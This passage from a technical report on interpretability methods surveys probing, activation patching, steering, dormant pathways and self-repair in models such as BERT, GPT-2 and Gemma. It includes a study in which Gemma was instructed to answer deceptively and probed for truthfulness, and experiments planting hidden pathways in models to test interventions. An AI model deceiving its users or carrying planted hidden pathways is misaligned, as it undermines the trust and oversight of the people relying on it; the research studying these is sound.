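The reading along $v$ is now zero on every input, but zero is not always a neutral value. If the reading is normally 5 when Anna is calm and 7 when she is angry, setting it to the average, 6, is safer.

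A harmless removal doesn't show that the model ignores the quantity. Suppose a later component reads along another direction $u$, and both directions have length 1. After the removal it receives

$$u \cdot h' = u \cdot h - (v \cdot h)(u \cdot v).$$

If $u$ is perpendicular to $v$, the component gets the same value after the removal as before, even if both directions carry information about Anna's anger. The removal tests only the direction that the probe found.

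In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues call an encoding "functional" if the model relies on it and "spurious" if a probe can read it but the model doesn't use it. They studied BERT, an older transformer that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. BERT relies on one subspace for whether a noun is singular or plural and on a separate one for verbs, so removing the noun's encoding from a verb would test the wrong subspace. The information passes from the noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other words, so removing it from the noun after layer 8 would probably be too late to affect the verb.

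The task must also depend on the property. Describing kitchen tiles, for example, doesn't depend on whether Anna is angry. Lasri and colleagues had BERT choose between "goes" and "go" in sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys [goes/go] to the movies", which it can't do reliably without information about whether the subject is singular.

### Amnesic probing

Removing the directions that one linear probe uses often leaves others from which a new probe can recover the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore train a linear probe, remove the directions it uses, and repeat on what is left until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. They then measure how well the model still performs its task.

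They applied this to six linguistic properties in BERT, just before the step that predicts the word. With the activations intact, BERT named the word correctly 94% of the time. (The word was visible in this test, which is why the figure is so high.)

| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Word accuracy after removal | After removing as many random directions |
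|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

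This method needs the random removals in the last column as a control, because deleting many directions does damage regardless of what they encode. Removing coarse part-of-speech information lowered BERT's score by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for removing random directions, which is good evidence that BERT uses that information. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker, because the method removed 96% of the available directions and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

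Elazar and colleagues also checked whether removing a property had deleted other information. They gave the model back the correct labels and retrained the final step. Accuracy returned to at least 92.7% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 73.8%, so removing grammatical relations must have deleted other information too.

The probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing this information slightly improved word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT uses it in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing the same information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 for phrase ends, compared with 0.2 and 0.4 for random directions. So even at this site, whether BERT uses phrase boundaries depends on the task.

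Probe accuracy was a poor guide to importance. The probes for coarse parts of speech and types of name were about equally accurate, but removing the first property hurt the model's performance three times as much as removing the second. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between accuracy and importance was about 0.09, though six cases are too few to rule out a real relationship.

### Swapping and steering

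In activation patching, with a source run $s$ and a target run $t$, the investigator can replace the whole vector at one position and layer, or only its component along a unit direction $v$:

$$h_t' = h_s \qquad \text{or} \qquad h_t' = h_t + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_t)\, v .$$

If swapping part of a source run's activations into a target run moves the output towards the source run's answer, the swapped part helps determine the output. Swapping a whole vector shows where this happens but not which quantity is responsible, because the vector also carries everything else that differs between the runs. Swapping only the component along the direction used to read the quantity is more specific, and its control is a change of the same size along random directions. Both tests also need a sham swap, in which the source differs from the target but has the same value of the quantity, so the output should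 stay the same.

Researchers can also swap only what one position passes to another, by replacing the keys and values that attention at the second position receives from the first. This tests that one route without intervening on the rest of the run.

Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction:

$$h' = h + \lambda v .$$

If behaviour changes, the later layers respond to the direction. They might not respond to the smaller variations that occur in ordinary text, and the next section covers how such a push can mislead. The investigator should repeat the test with random directions of the same length at the same place, and compare the effect $e$ with the mean and spread of their effects:

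$$z = \frac{e - \mu_{\text{random}}}{\sigma_{\text{random}}} .$$

None of these tests can show that a quantity has no effect anywhere. An edit may change nothing because the model has a second copy of the value at a neighbouring token, already used the value in an earlier layer, or overwrites the edit in a later one.

### Readable and causal in a model that counts

Swaps and probes can give conflicting results in both directions. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes on a grid, and it made no errors on the test images. A vision transformer splits an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The model gives its answer from an extra token, the CLS token, which belongs to no patch.

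In the basic experiment, one image has two objects, A and B, and the other has only A. Huang and Chang copied the activations at object A from the first image into the second. When they did this in the middle layers, the model answered 2 instead of 1, and copying in the reverse direction made it answer 1 instead of 2. Since both images have an object at that position, the tokens there must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

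The researchers also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens. Combining the two experiments gives four cases.

| | Swap changes the answer | Swap has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Readable (probe accuracy above 90%) | CLS token, final layers | Object tokens, final layers; CLS token, middle layers |
| Weakly readable | Object tokens, middle layers | CLS token, early layers |

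There are plausible explanations for why some counts are readable but don't affect the answer. The answer comes from the CLS token, so after the last attention block, nothing at an object token can affect the answer. The count there is left over from earlier processing. Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still updating the CLS token, and these later updates may outweigh the swapped value.

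The opposite mismatch also occurs: object tokens affect the answer, but a probe reads the count from them poorly. This is consistent with the tokens carrying only partial information about the count. With three objects in the source image and one in the target, swapping the tokens of the shared object raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. With four objects, swapping the tokens of one object raised the answer from 1 to 2, and swapping those of two raised it to 3 in some layers, but no combination of three produced 4. The tokens seem to move the count in the right direction without encoding its exact value. A probe trained to predict the exact count would miss such a signal, and an investigator who relied on probes would look for the mechanism in the wrong layers.

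The patterns held across 20 image pairs, but all the results came from one trained model. The swaps also replaced whole vectors, so they locate the influence but don't identify which direction carries it.

### Depth and distance in bracket sequences

Bracket sequences allow a cleaner test because the investigator knows every quantity a correct solution could use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer on balanced sequences such as "([{}])", with 20 or more types of bracket. The depth, or number of brackets still open, after each token in this example is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. To close a bracket correctly, the model needs the type of the most recent unclosed bracket.

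Linear probes could read the depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting. At a closing bracket, the second layer put at least 98% of its attention on the matching open bracket, so the attention pattern also showed which open bracket the model was using. Sharma and colleagues then intervened on each quantity and measured accuracy on brackets that close at least ten positions after they open.

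Removing the depth direction had no effect in the harder versions of the task, although the probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the true depth. Removing a small subspace for distance had almost no effect, while removing a random subspace of the same size hurt performance substantially, so the directions the probe found mattered less than arbitrary ones. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its opener cut accuracy by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for blocking a random connection.

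Activation patching showed that the model retrieves the bracket in the second attention block. Restoring the correct activations at the closing position before that block recovered none of the correct answers, while restoring them just after it recovered all of them. Results were similar for the same design trained on sentences in which a verb has to agree with a distant subject. Blocking only the connection from the subject to the verb reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

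The interventions differ in scope, which exaggerates the contrast. Blocking the connection removes all the information it carries from the opening bracket, including the bracket's type, whereas removing depth deletes one number that a model doesn't need to predict the right closing bracket. Depth matters for predicting whether any bracket can close at all, which the accuracy score didn't measure.

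Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the queries and keys, and found that the readable directions help determine where the second layer attends. Removing these directions from the stream may have had so little effect because the removal came after the layer had computed where to attend. The removal therefore shows that depth and distance are unnecessary for one prediction at the site tested, but it doesn't show that they are unused.

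### Intermediate results that don't travel the route

A formula can suggest which intermediate results a model should compute, and probes may then find them all. In *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), Darade and Thorat trained 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. If $D$ is the digit's position, counting from 0 on the right, the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B .$$

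For $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$, one would compute $16^1 = 16$, divide 255 by 16 to get about 15.9, round down to 15, and take the remainder after dividing by 16, which is 15. Three models trained from different random starts were right 99.8% of the time on combinations of $N$ and $B$ that weren't in their training data.

At the token that states $D$, linear probes recovered $B^D$ almost perfectly and explained 96% of the variance in the quotient $N/B^D$. A linear formula using only $N$, $B$ and $D$ explained 25% and 50% of the variance, respectively. Probes also recovered the answer late in the network, at the output positions. But probes could read much of the same information from the untrained networks, which was an early reason not to conclude from these results that the model works through the formula in stages and passes the quotient to the output.

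Darade and Thorat tested the conclusion by swapping the keys and values that the output positions receive from the $D$ token, in every layer. One such swap is between the example above and a second problem with $N = 100$, where the quotient is 6.25 and the answer is 6. If the output relied on the quotient at the $D$ token, this swap should have moved the answer away from 15.

| What differs in the second problem | Keeps its original answer | Gives the second problem's answer |
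|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | |
| $B$ | 100% | |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The route carries the requested position and nothing about $N$ or $B$ that affects the answer. The choice of second problems makes this test much more informative than simply blocking the route. Blocking it in all layers reduced accuracy to 32%, which shows that something on the route matters, but that could equally be the quotient. The timing also fit the quotient poorly. Blocking only layers 4 to 9 did almost no harm, while blocking layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%.

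The researchers searched for a smaller set of connections that could do the task and found mostly separate paths for $N$, $B$ and $D$, which meet at the output positions. With only about a fifth of the candidate connections, the model still got 93% of problems right. The researchers didn't work out how the output positions combine the three inputs. The model might compute a quotient there, so the result rules out one way of computing the quotient but doesn't show that the model isn't using the formula.

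### Splitting a truthfulness probe into units

A probe direction is often a mixture, and some of its parts may affect behaviour more than others. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a truthfulness probe on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The prompts contained simple factual statements and instructed the model to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last prompt token in layer 20.

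The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 units to split the activation into units with values $f_i$ and directions $d_i$. The probe's reading is then approximately

$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i).$$

They ranked the units by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a unit's direction aligns with the probe's, and again by how fast the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with the unit's value. The top 16 units in the two rankings had only 2 in common, and the top 200 had 22. They then removed several sets of 16 units by subtracting $f_i d_i$ for each unit and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

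| What they removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | |
| 16 units that contribute most to the reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 units high in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| 16 units most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| 16 units with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random units | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The units most aligned with the probe changed its reading three times as much as the units high in both rankings did, but flipped half as many answers. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe's weights alone don't identify what the model uses.

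The table also limits how far the paper's title applies. Removing the whole direction flips 18.1% of answers, so this readable quantity does affect behaviour. The second row, which ranks units by both their alignment and how strongly they fire, has almost the same effect with only 16 units. Those units also shift the probe's reading the most. The failure therefore comes from ranking units by their weights while ignoring whether they fire.

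The random units are a weak control because most units in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given token, and removing an inactive unit changes nothing. The units most aligned with the probe are a better control for the size of the change. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the units high in both rankings, but flipped fewer answers.

The removals also did not make the model honest. In one test with 800 statements, removing the units high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. The units appear to make the model more likely to output the word "True". All these results come from one layer and one token of one model, and even removing the whole direction left more than 80% of answers unchanged.

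### The right variable in the wrong place

Changing a readable quantity at the wrong token can give a null result even when the model uses that quantity. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave models long strings of identical items, such as comma-separated letters, and asked how many there were. They looked for the count inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

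At the last token of the prompt, a linear probe could read the count at every depth tested. In the early layers, its rounded output was correct 69% to 96% of the time. Changing the activations so that the probe read a different count left the answer unchanged at almost every layer of every model, even though the model answers immediately after this token.

The last token does carry the answer in another form. When Dai and Fan replaced its entire final-layer vector with one from another prompt, the model gave the first token of the other prompt's answer, even when they restored the original value along the count direction. The answer depends on a different subspace, which the network writes to in its late layers. The network also writes to this subspace when it merely copies a number from the prompt.

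They then shifted the count at every item position, from the middle layers onwards. In three of the six models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each item added to the count, while random shifts of the same size had little effect. A test at the last token alone would have classed the count as readable but unused in these models, although by then they had already used the count from the item positions.

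A larger swap is further evidence that the item positions matter. Dai and Fan replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a string of a different length, then let the model continue counting. The answer matched the other string's count plus the new items in 10 of 13 cases for one model, 9 of 20 for another and 7 of 18 for a third. Sham swaps between strings with the same count had no effect.

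The evidence for the mid-depth route is still partial. A shift that fully controlled the count would move the answer by 1 per item, but three models didn't respond to the shift at all. Those models may encode the count along a different direction at the items, or use an untested route. The effect also nearly vanished on strings too long for the models to count reliably.

### What "readable before causal" means

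In the counting vision transformer, the CLS token became readable in the middle layers and causal only in the final ones, so "before" referred to depth. In the subtitle of *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) states that internal representations become readable before they become causal, but there "before" means earlier in training. Xun compared six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each at eight points in training between 1,000 and 143,000 steps.

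For each version, Xun trained probes on four families of short tasks, then steered the model along the probe's direction and scored the effect against random directions with the $z$ formula above. The probes were nearly perfect (AUROC of at least 0.99) from the first saved version of every model. Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. Four of the other five effects were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps, and the only positive one disappeared by the next saved version.

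These results support "readable without being steerable" much better than "readable before causal". Steering along these directions still had no detectable effect in the final versions of the models, so the study did not show the directions becoming causal. The probes also succeeded at the earliest step tested, so the study could not have found a causal effect before readability. It included no untrained version for comparison, so the labels may have been readable from the prompts before the models had learned anything.

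No measured effect exceeded 0.016 on the scale of the answer score, well below the noise level that Xun reports for the two largest models (0.029 and 0.033). The single positive result came from the largest model. Five of the 48 tests fell outside the range of −2 to 2, while about two should do so by chance alone.

The strength of the push is another difficulty. Xun added a vector of length 1, but the typical reading along the probe's direction in the largest model grew from 0.038 to 2.16 during training. The same push was about 26 times the typical reading at the start and less than half of it at the end. Xun also tried several strengths and found flat responses, which makes a weak push a less likely explanation for the null results. But every push was along one direction at one site, and that kind of test missed the count in Dai and Fan's models.

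Xun fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. The results for both main hypotheses, about how the onset changes with model size and with training, were indeterminate. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo 2, another family of open models, found similar but smaller effects, which count as weak evidence under the study's rules. To show a real lag, researchers would need to find a direction or route that changes the answer in the finished model, then search earlier versions for the step at which it first did so.

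## How an intervention can create the activity it measures

Swaps, removals and steering all rely on the assumption that the rest of the network computes as usual after the edit. But an edit can activate a pathway that is inactive in every ordinary run, which makes an unused direction look important. The assumption can also fail when another component takes over from a removed one, hiding the removed component's importance.

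### A patch that works through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the first error with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes a hidden state with three entries, and combines them into an output:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3 .$$

The output always equals $x$, and the signal seems to travel through the third entry. The first entry also equals $x$ but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but is zero on every input.

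Now patch along the direction $(1,1,0)$ from a run with $x=5$ into a run with $x=1$. Scaling the direction to length 1 gives

$$h' = (1,0,1) + \frac{5-1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (3,2,1), \qquad y' = 2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5 .$$

The patch succeeds completely, because 5 is what the network outputs when $x=5$. But changing the first entry to 5 has no effect on the output, and the second entry is zero in both runs, so patching either one alone leaves the output at 1. Patching along the combined direction works because the first entry differs between the runs and the second affects the output.

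Makelov and colleagues call the first entry "causally disconnected" and the second "dormant". Swapping a dormant entry's value between ordinary runs has almost no effect on the output, but setting it to other values would change it. In this report's terms, $x$ is readable but unused in the first entry, and the second entry's potential effect exists only in the weights.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

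The researchers then looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small, using texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second. "Name mover" heads in later layers use this signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these heads but contributes little as a whole.

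Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a direction for the signal. DAS adjusts a direction by gradient descent until swapping activations along it changes the answer as intended. They ran it on the MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons and on the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations, the matrix's nullspace, never reach the stream. Makelov and colleagues split the MLP direction into a part inside the nullspace and a part outside it. For the residual stream, they treated any part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries as disconnected.

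The score below is the percentage by which a patch reduces the model's log odds of the right name over the wrong one. A score above 100% means that, on average, the log odds favor the wrong name after the patch.

| What they swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
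| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping the whole MLP vector didn't help. The residual-stream direction passed both tests. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so a successful patch there doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned. They expect such directions in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream.

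They found the same pattern when changing facts in GPT-2 XL, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They also showed that some methods for editing facts in a model's weights are nearly equivalent to these patches. An edit can therefore succeed by creating a new pathway in a layer that never stored the fact.

### The dispute over "mediates"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these results illusions. They first apply the nullspace test to $(0,0,1)$, the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct in the small network. This direction splits into $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, which the output weights ignore, and $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching with only the second part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct direction.

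This result depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as an ordinary patch requires, the output is exactly 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to widen the gap. Even with rescaling, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network, because the direction $(1,1,0)$ has the same remainder after rescaling and also gives 5.

Their second argument is that the network has another equally valid description. We can rewrite the output as

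$$y = (h_1+h_2) - (h_1-h_2) + h_3,$$

which equals $x - x + x$ on every input. On this description, $(1,1,0)$ carries a real copy of $x$, and another copy normally cancels its effect. The patch changes only the first term, which gives $5-1+1=5$. Makelov and colleagues accept that the small network is ambiguous in this way. They find the cancelling description implausible in GPT-2, because it would require nearly perfect cancellation in many MLP layers, including ones with random weights.

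Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP patch flipped only 4.2% of answers despite a score of 46.7%. A score can be near 50% when a probability has moved only from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of concern in their paper. They note that several components often share a signal, so one that shifts half the log odds matters even if it can't flip the answer alone. The objection to the factual experiment is stronger. That experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction might only produce the other answer. The experiment with names avoids this problem by testing on new names and sentence templates.

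When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they got similar results. Patching the residual stream flipped 70% of answers, and patching the MLP flipped 4%. The two groups agree on where the signal can be controlled but disagree about what a successful patch establishes. "Mediates" could mean that setting a direction controls the output, or that the quantity's ordinary effect passes through that direction. Makelov and colleagues show that a direction can control the output without carrying the quantity's ordinary effect. Wu and colleagues show that the presence of a nullspace component is not enough to prove that a direction doesn't carry this effect.

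To support the second meaning, a patch should keep the network in states that real inputs produce. Wu and colleagues write that swaps do this by construction, but that is true only when the whole state is swapped. Swapping part of it can create a state such as $(3,2,1)$, which no value of $x$ produces.

### Edits that leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions commonly produce states outside a network's natural distribution. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius $r$. Replacing the first coordinate of $(0,r)$ with that of $(r,0)$ gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant, Han and colleagues also measured shifts away from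 the natural distribution for three common methods: adding the mean difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and DAS. Steering can move activations even further, since some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

Leaving the natural range does no harm if the later layers ignore the change. A small example from the same paper shows when it does. A network adds up the outputs of three units and classifies the input as A if the total is positive. The third unit computes

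$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4),$$

which is zero for all natural states of both classes. Adding the mean difference $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$ to a class B state, $(0,0,1,0)$, gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. The third unit now outputs 0.5 and the other two output nothing. The classification changes to A, but only because of a unit that no natural input activates.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited state to the nearest point in the region between the natural class A states. The classification then no longer changes, which they take to confirm that the effect was unnatural. This check is also imperfect. The nearest point is $(0.5,0.5,1,0)$, the average of the two natural A states, which the network doesn't classify as A either. There may be no input that produces an average of natural states, so a patch can fail this check because the "corrected" state is itself unnatural.

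An edit may also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the edited network outputs A until an unrelated signal passes 0.75, then switches to a third class. Normally, the signal would have to reach at least 1 to cause this switch. Testing the edit in only one context would miss the change.

### Planted pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether, when natural and unnatural states both vary, distance from the natural states can identify the patches that succeed for the wrong reason. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change. After each of about 1.4 million interventions on the residual stream, the researchers could switch off the pathways and check whether any success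 depended on the pathways.

On one task, choosing between "he" and "she", two common distance measures were worse than guessing at identifying which successful interventions relied on a planted pathway (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). Interventions that relied on the planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural states than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can let a small, typical-looking change to the state change the choice, whereas a genuine intervention often has to make a larger one.

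Testing later layers worked better. They reran each edited pass while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual, it reached only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models. Moving the activations towards nearby natural ones before the test raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 in most cases, but Qwen2.5-7B on the pronoun task was still no better than chance.

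Optimised searches are particularly likely to find such pathways. When the planted pathways used out-of-range neurons, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. Steering that overshoots carries a similar risk. When swaps in the Pythia models were scaled by factors of up to 4, DAS directions fitted before the planting still got 39% to 63% of their successes mainly through the planted pathways.

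How often this happens in unmodified models is less clear. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The exception was a version of DAS that could not use the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of that version's 154 successes on a task about singular and plural verbs depended on such neurons.

The low rates don't settle the earlier dispute. The measure detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which only the combination of neurons was unusual, so it could have missed most natural cases of that kind. And the interventions were on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues expected fewer problems than inside an MLP.

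### When another component takes over

The opposite error occurs when removing a component does little damage because later components compensate for the loss. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that can perform the same function as the name movers. They suspected that these heads resulted from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages other parts to learn the same job.

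Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the most likely next token. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and recompute the later layers.

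Removing a layer should do at least as much damage as losing its direct contribution, because it might also disrupt later layers. In most cases it did less. We can write the loss as

$$\text{loss after removal} = \text{direct effect} - \text{compensation}.$$

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost score. An attention layer that directly contributed 10 points would therefore seem to contribute only 3. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation, which measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored.

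The compensation came from two sources. In some cases a later attention layer increased its contribution, as layer 20 did after layer 18 was removed. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. The other source was late MLPs that normally lower the score of the most likely token. When an attention layer no longer raised that score, these MLPs lowered it less. They accounted for almost all of the compensation at layer 23.

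Individual attention heads show similar behaviour on ordinary text. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it in Pythia-1B over a million tokens, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. For many heads in the later layers, when the head was removed, the components after it made up for part of the loss.

Rescaling the final vector may compensate for part of a head's removal even if no other component changes its behaviour. Suppose the final vector is $(8,6)$, where the first entry supports the answer and one head supplies 6 of the 8. The vector has length 10, so rescaling it to length 1 gives a reading of 0.8. Removing the head leaves $(2,6)$, which has a length of about 6.3 and gives a reading of 0.32. With the original scaling factor, the reading would have been 0.2, so rescaling recovers about a fifth of the expected drop. McGrath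 and colleagues kept the scaling factor fixed when measuring direct effects.

### Whether a backup is latent before the removal

Before the removal, a backup component could be silent or already contributing a little. Suppose a head adds nothing to the answer's score in an intact run and 7 points after another head is removed. The removal activated a contribution that had existed only in the weights. If the head instead goes from 2 points to 9, it was already active and the removal strengthened its contribution. The late MLPs that McGrath and colleagues found were also active before the removal, so they were not latent, but they became less active after it.

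Their experiments can't distinguish the first two possibilities for individual heads. They measured whole attention layers, and a layer's increase from 2 points to 9 could come from one head that was already active, one that had been silent, or both. Even a head that writes nothing in the intact run may be reading the other head's output through its queries every time, since it has to respond when that output is missing.

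If a suspected backup becomes more active after the main component is removed, the intervention caused that increase, so it doesn't show that the backup helps with the same prompt in ordinary use. The investigator should therefore measure the backup's direct effect in the intact run before removing anything. Removing only the backup is a weaker test, since the main component may still do the whole job.

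### Checks on an intervention

Researchers can first patch whole vectors from real inputs before trying a fitted direction. If the direction works but the whole vector doesn't, as in GPT-2's MLP, either something in the rest of the vector normally counteracts the direction, or the direction uses a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for directions in the residual stream because every update to a position passes through it. Even a whole vector from a real input may combine with the rest of the target run in a way that doesn't occur naturally.

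The investigator can then test the parts of the direction separately. In the small network, each entry of $(1,1,0)$ fails on its own, and the second is zero in all natural runs. For an MLP, it makes sense to separate the part of the direction in the nullspace from the rest. A large nullspace part is a reason to look more closely, but Wu and colleagues' argument shows that it isn't enough to reject a direction.

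Comparing the edited run with natural runs, both at the edit and in later layers, also helps. Liu and Chen's results favour the later layers, and they used the same idea during the search. In GPT-2 small, they penalised DAS for pushing later MLP activations away from natural ones. For pathways with out-of-range neurons, the share of successes on the pronoun task that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while DAS still succeeded in 87% to 89% of cases. When they kept the penalty but also barred DAS from the model's real signal, it succeeded less often, and at least 92% of its remaining successes still came mainly from the planted pathways. Grant and colleagues tested a similar penalty at the edit itself and reduced the shift in a seven-billion-parameter model without losing accuracy, but they warn that a smaller shift doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

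If removing a component seems harmless, the investigator can remove it together with its likely backups. As with the redundant pieces in parameter decomposition, if the joint removal hurts performance much more than the separate removals combined, this suggests that one was compensating for the other. A larger removal also takes the network further from its natural states, so the same test should pair the component with randomly chosen heads from the backup's layer. If removing those pairs hurts performance about as much, the extra harm is probably general damage.

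## Separating what a model can report from its automatic processing

A model that breaks lines of text at the right width must use some measure of each line's length, but it may not be able to state the number of characters or calculate with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) proposes that the quantities a model can report share a common format, which the model also uses for reasoning it doesn't write down. The study, from Anthropic, mostly concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5.

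The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. Information is accessible in this functional sense when a person can talk about it and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether such access in a language model involves any experience.

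### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens reads an intermediate activation as words by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as if it were the final vector. This works in late layers but poorly in earlier ones, where the model represents the same content in different directions. The Jacobian lens translates the activation into the final layer's format before multiplying by $W_U$.

Suppose we change the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a small amount $\delta$. The final activation at the same or a later position $t'$ then changes by approximately

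$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\, \delta .$$

The matrix of derivatives is called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues average it over both positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, then apply the unembedding matrix:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{passage}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

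The output is a ranking of every token in the vocabulary. If $u_w$ is the row of $W_U$ for token $w$, the token's score before rescaling is

$$u_w \cdot J_\ell h_\ell = v_w \cdot h_\ell, \qquad v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w .$$

Each token therefore has its own direction $v_w$ at each layer, called a J-lens vector. An investigator can use it like a probe direction, although it comes from effects on the output rather than from labelled examples. (For Sonnet 4.5 the derivatives stop one layer short of the end, because including the last layer sometimes added noise.)

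Averaging the Jacobian over many passages separates a general readiness to say a word from the use of a concept in one text. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in a typical passage. In a riddle that asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the same push raises the score of "8" by 3, but only one passage in a hundred is such a riddle. The average effects are 0.5 on "spider" and 0.03 on "8", so the lens associates the direction with "spider", whereas a Jacobian from the riddle alone would have associated it with "8".

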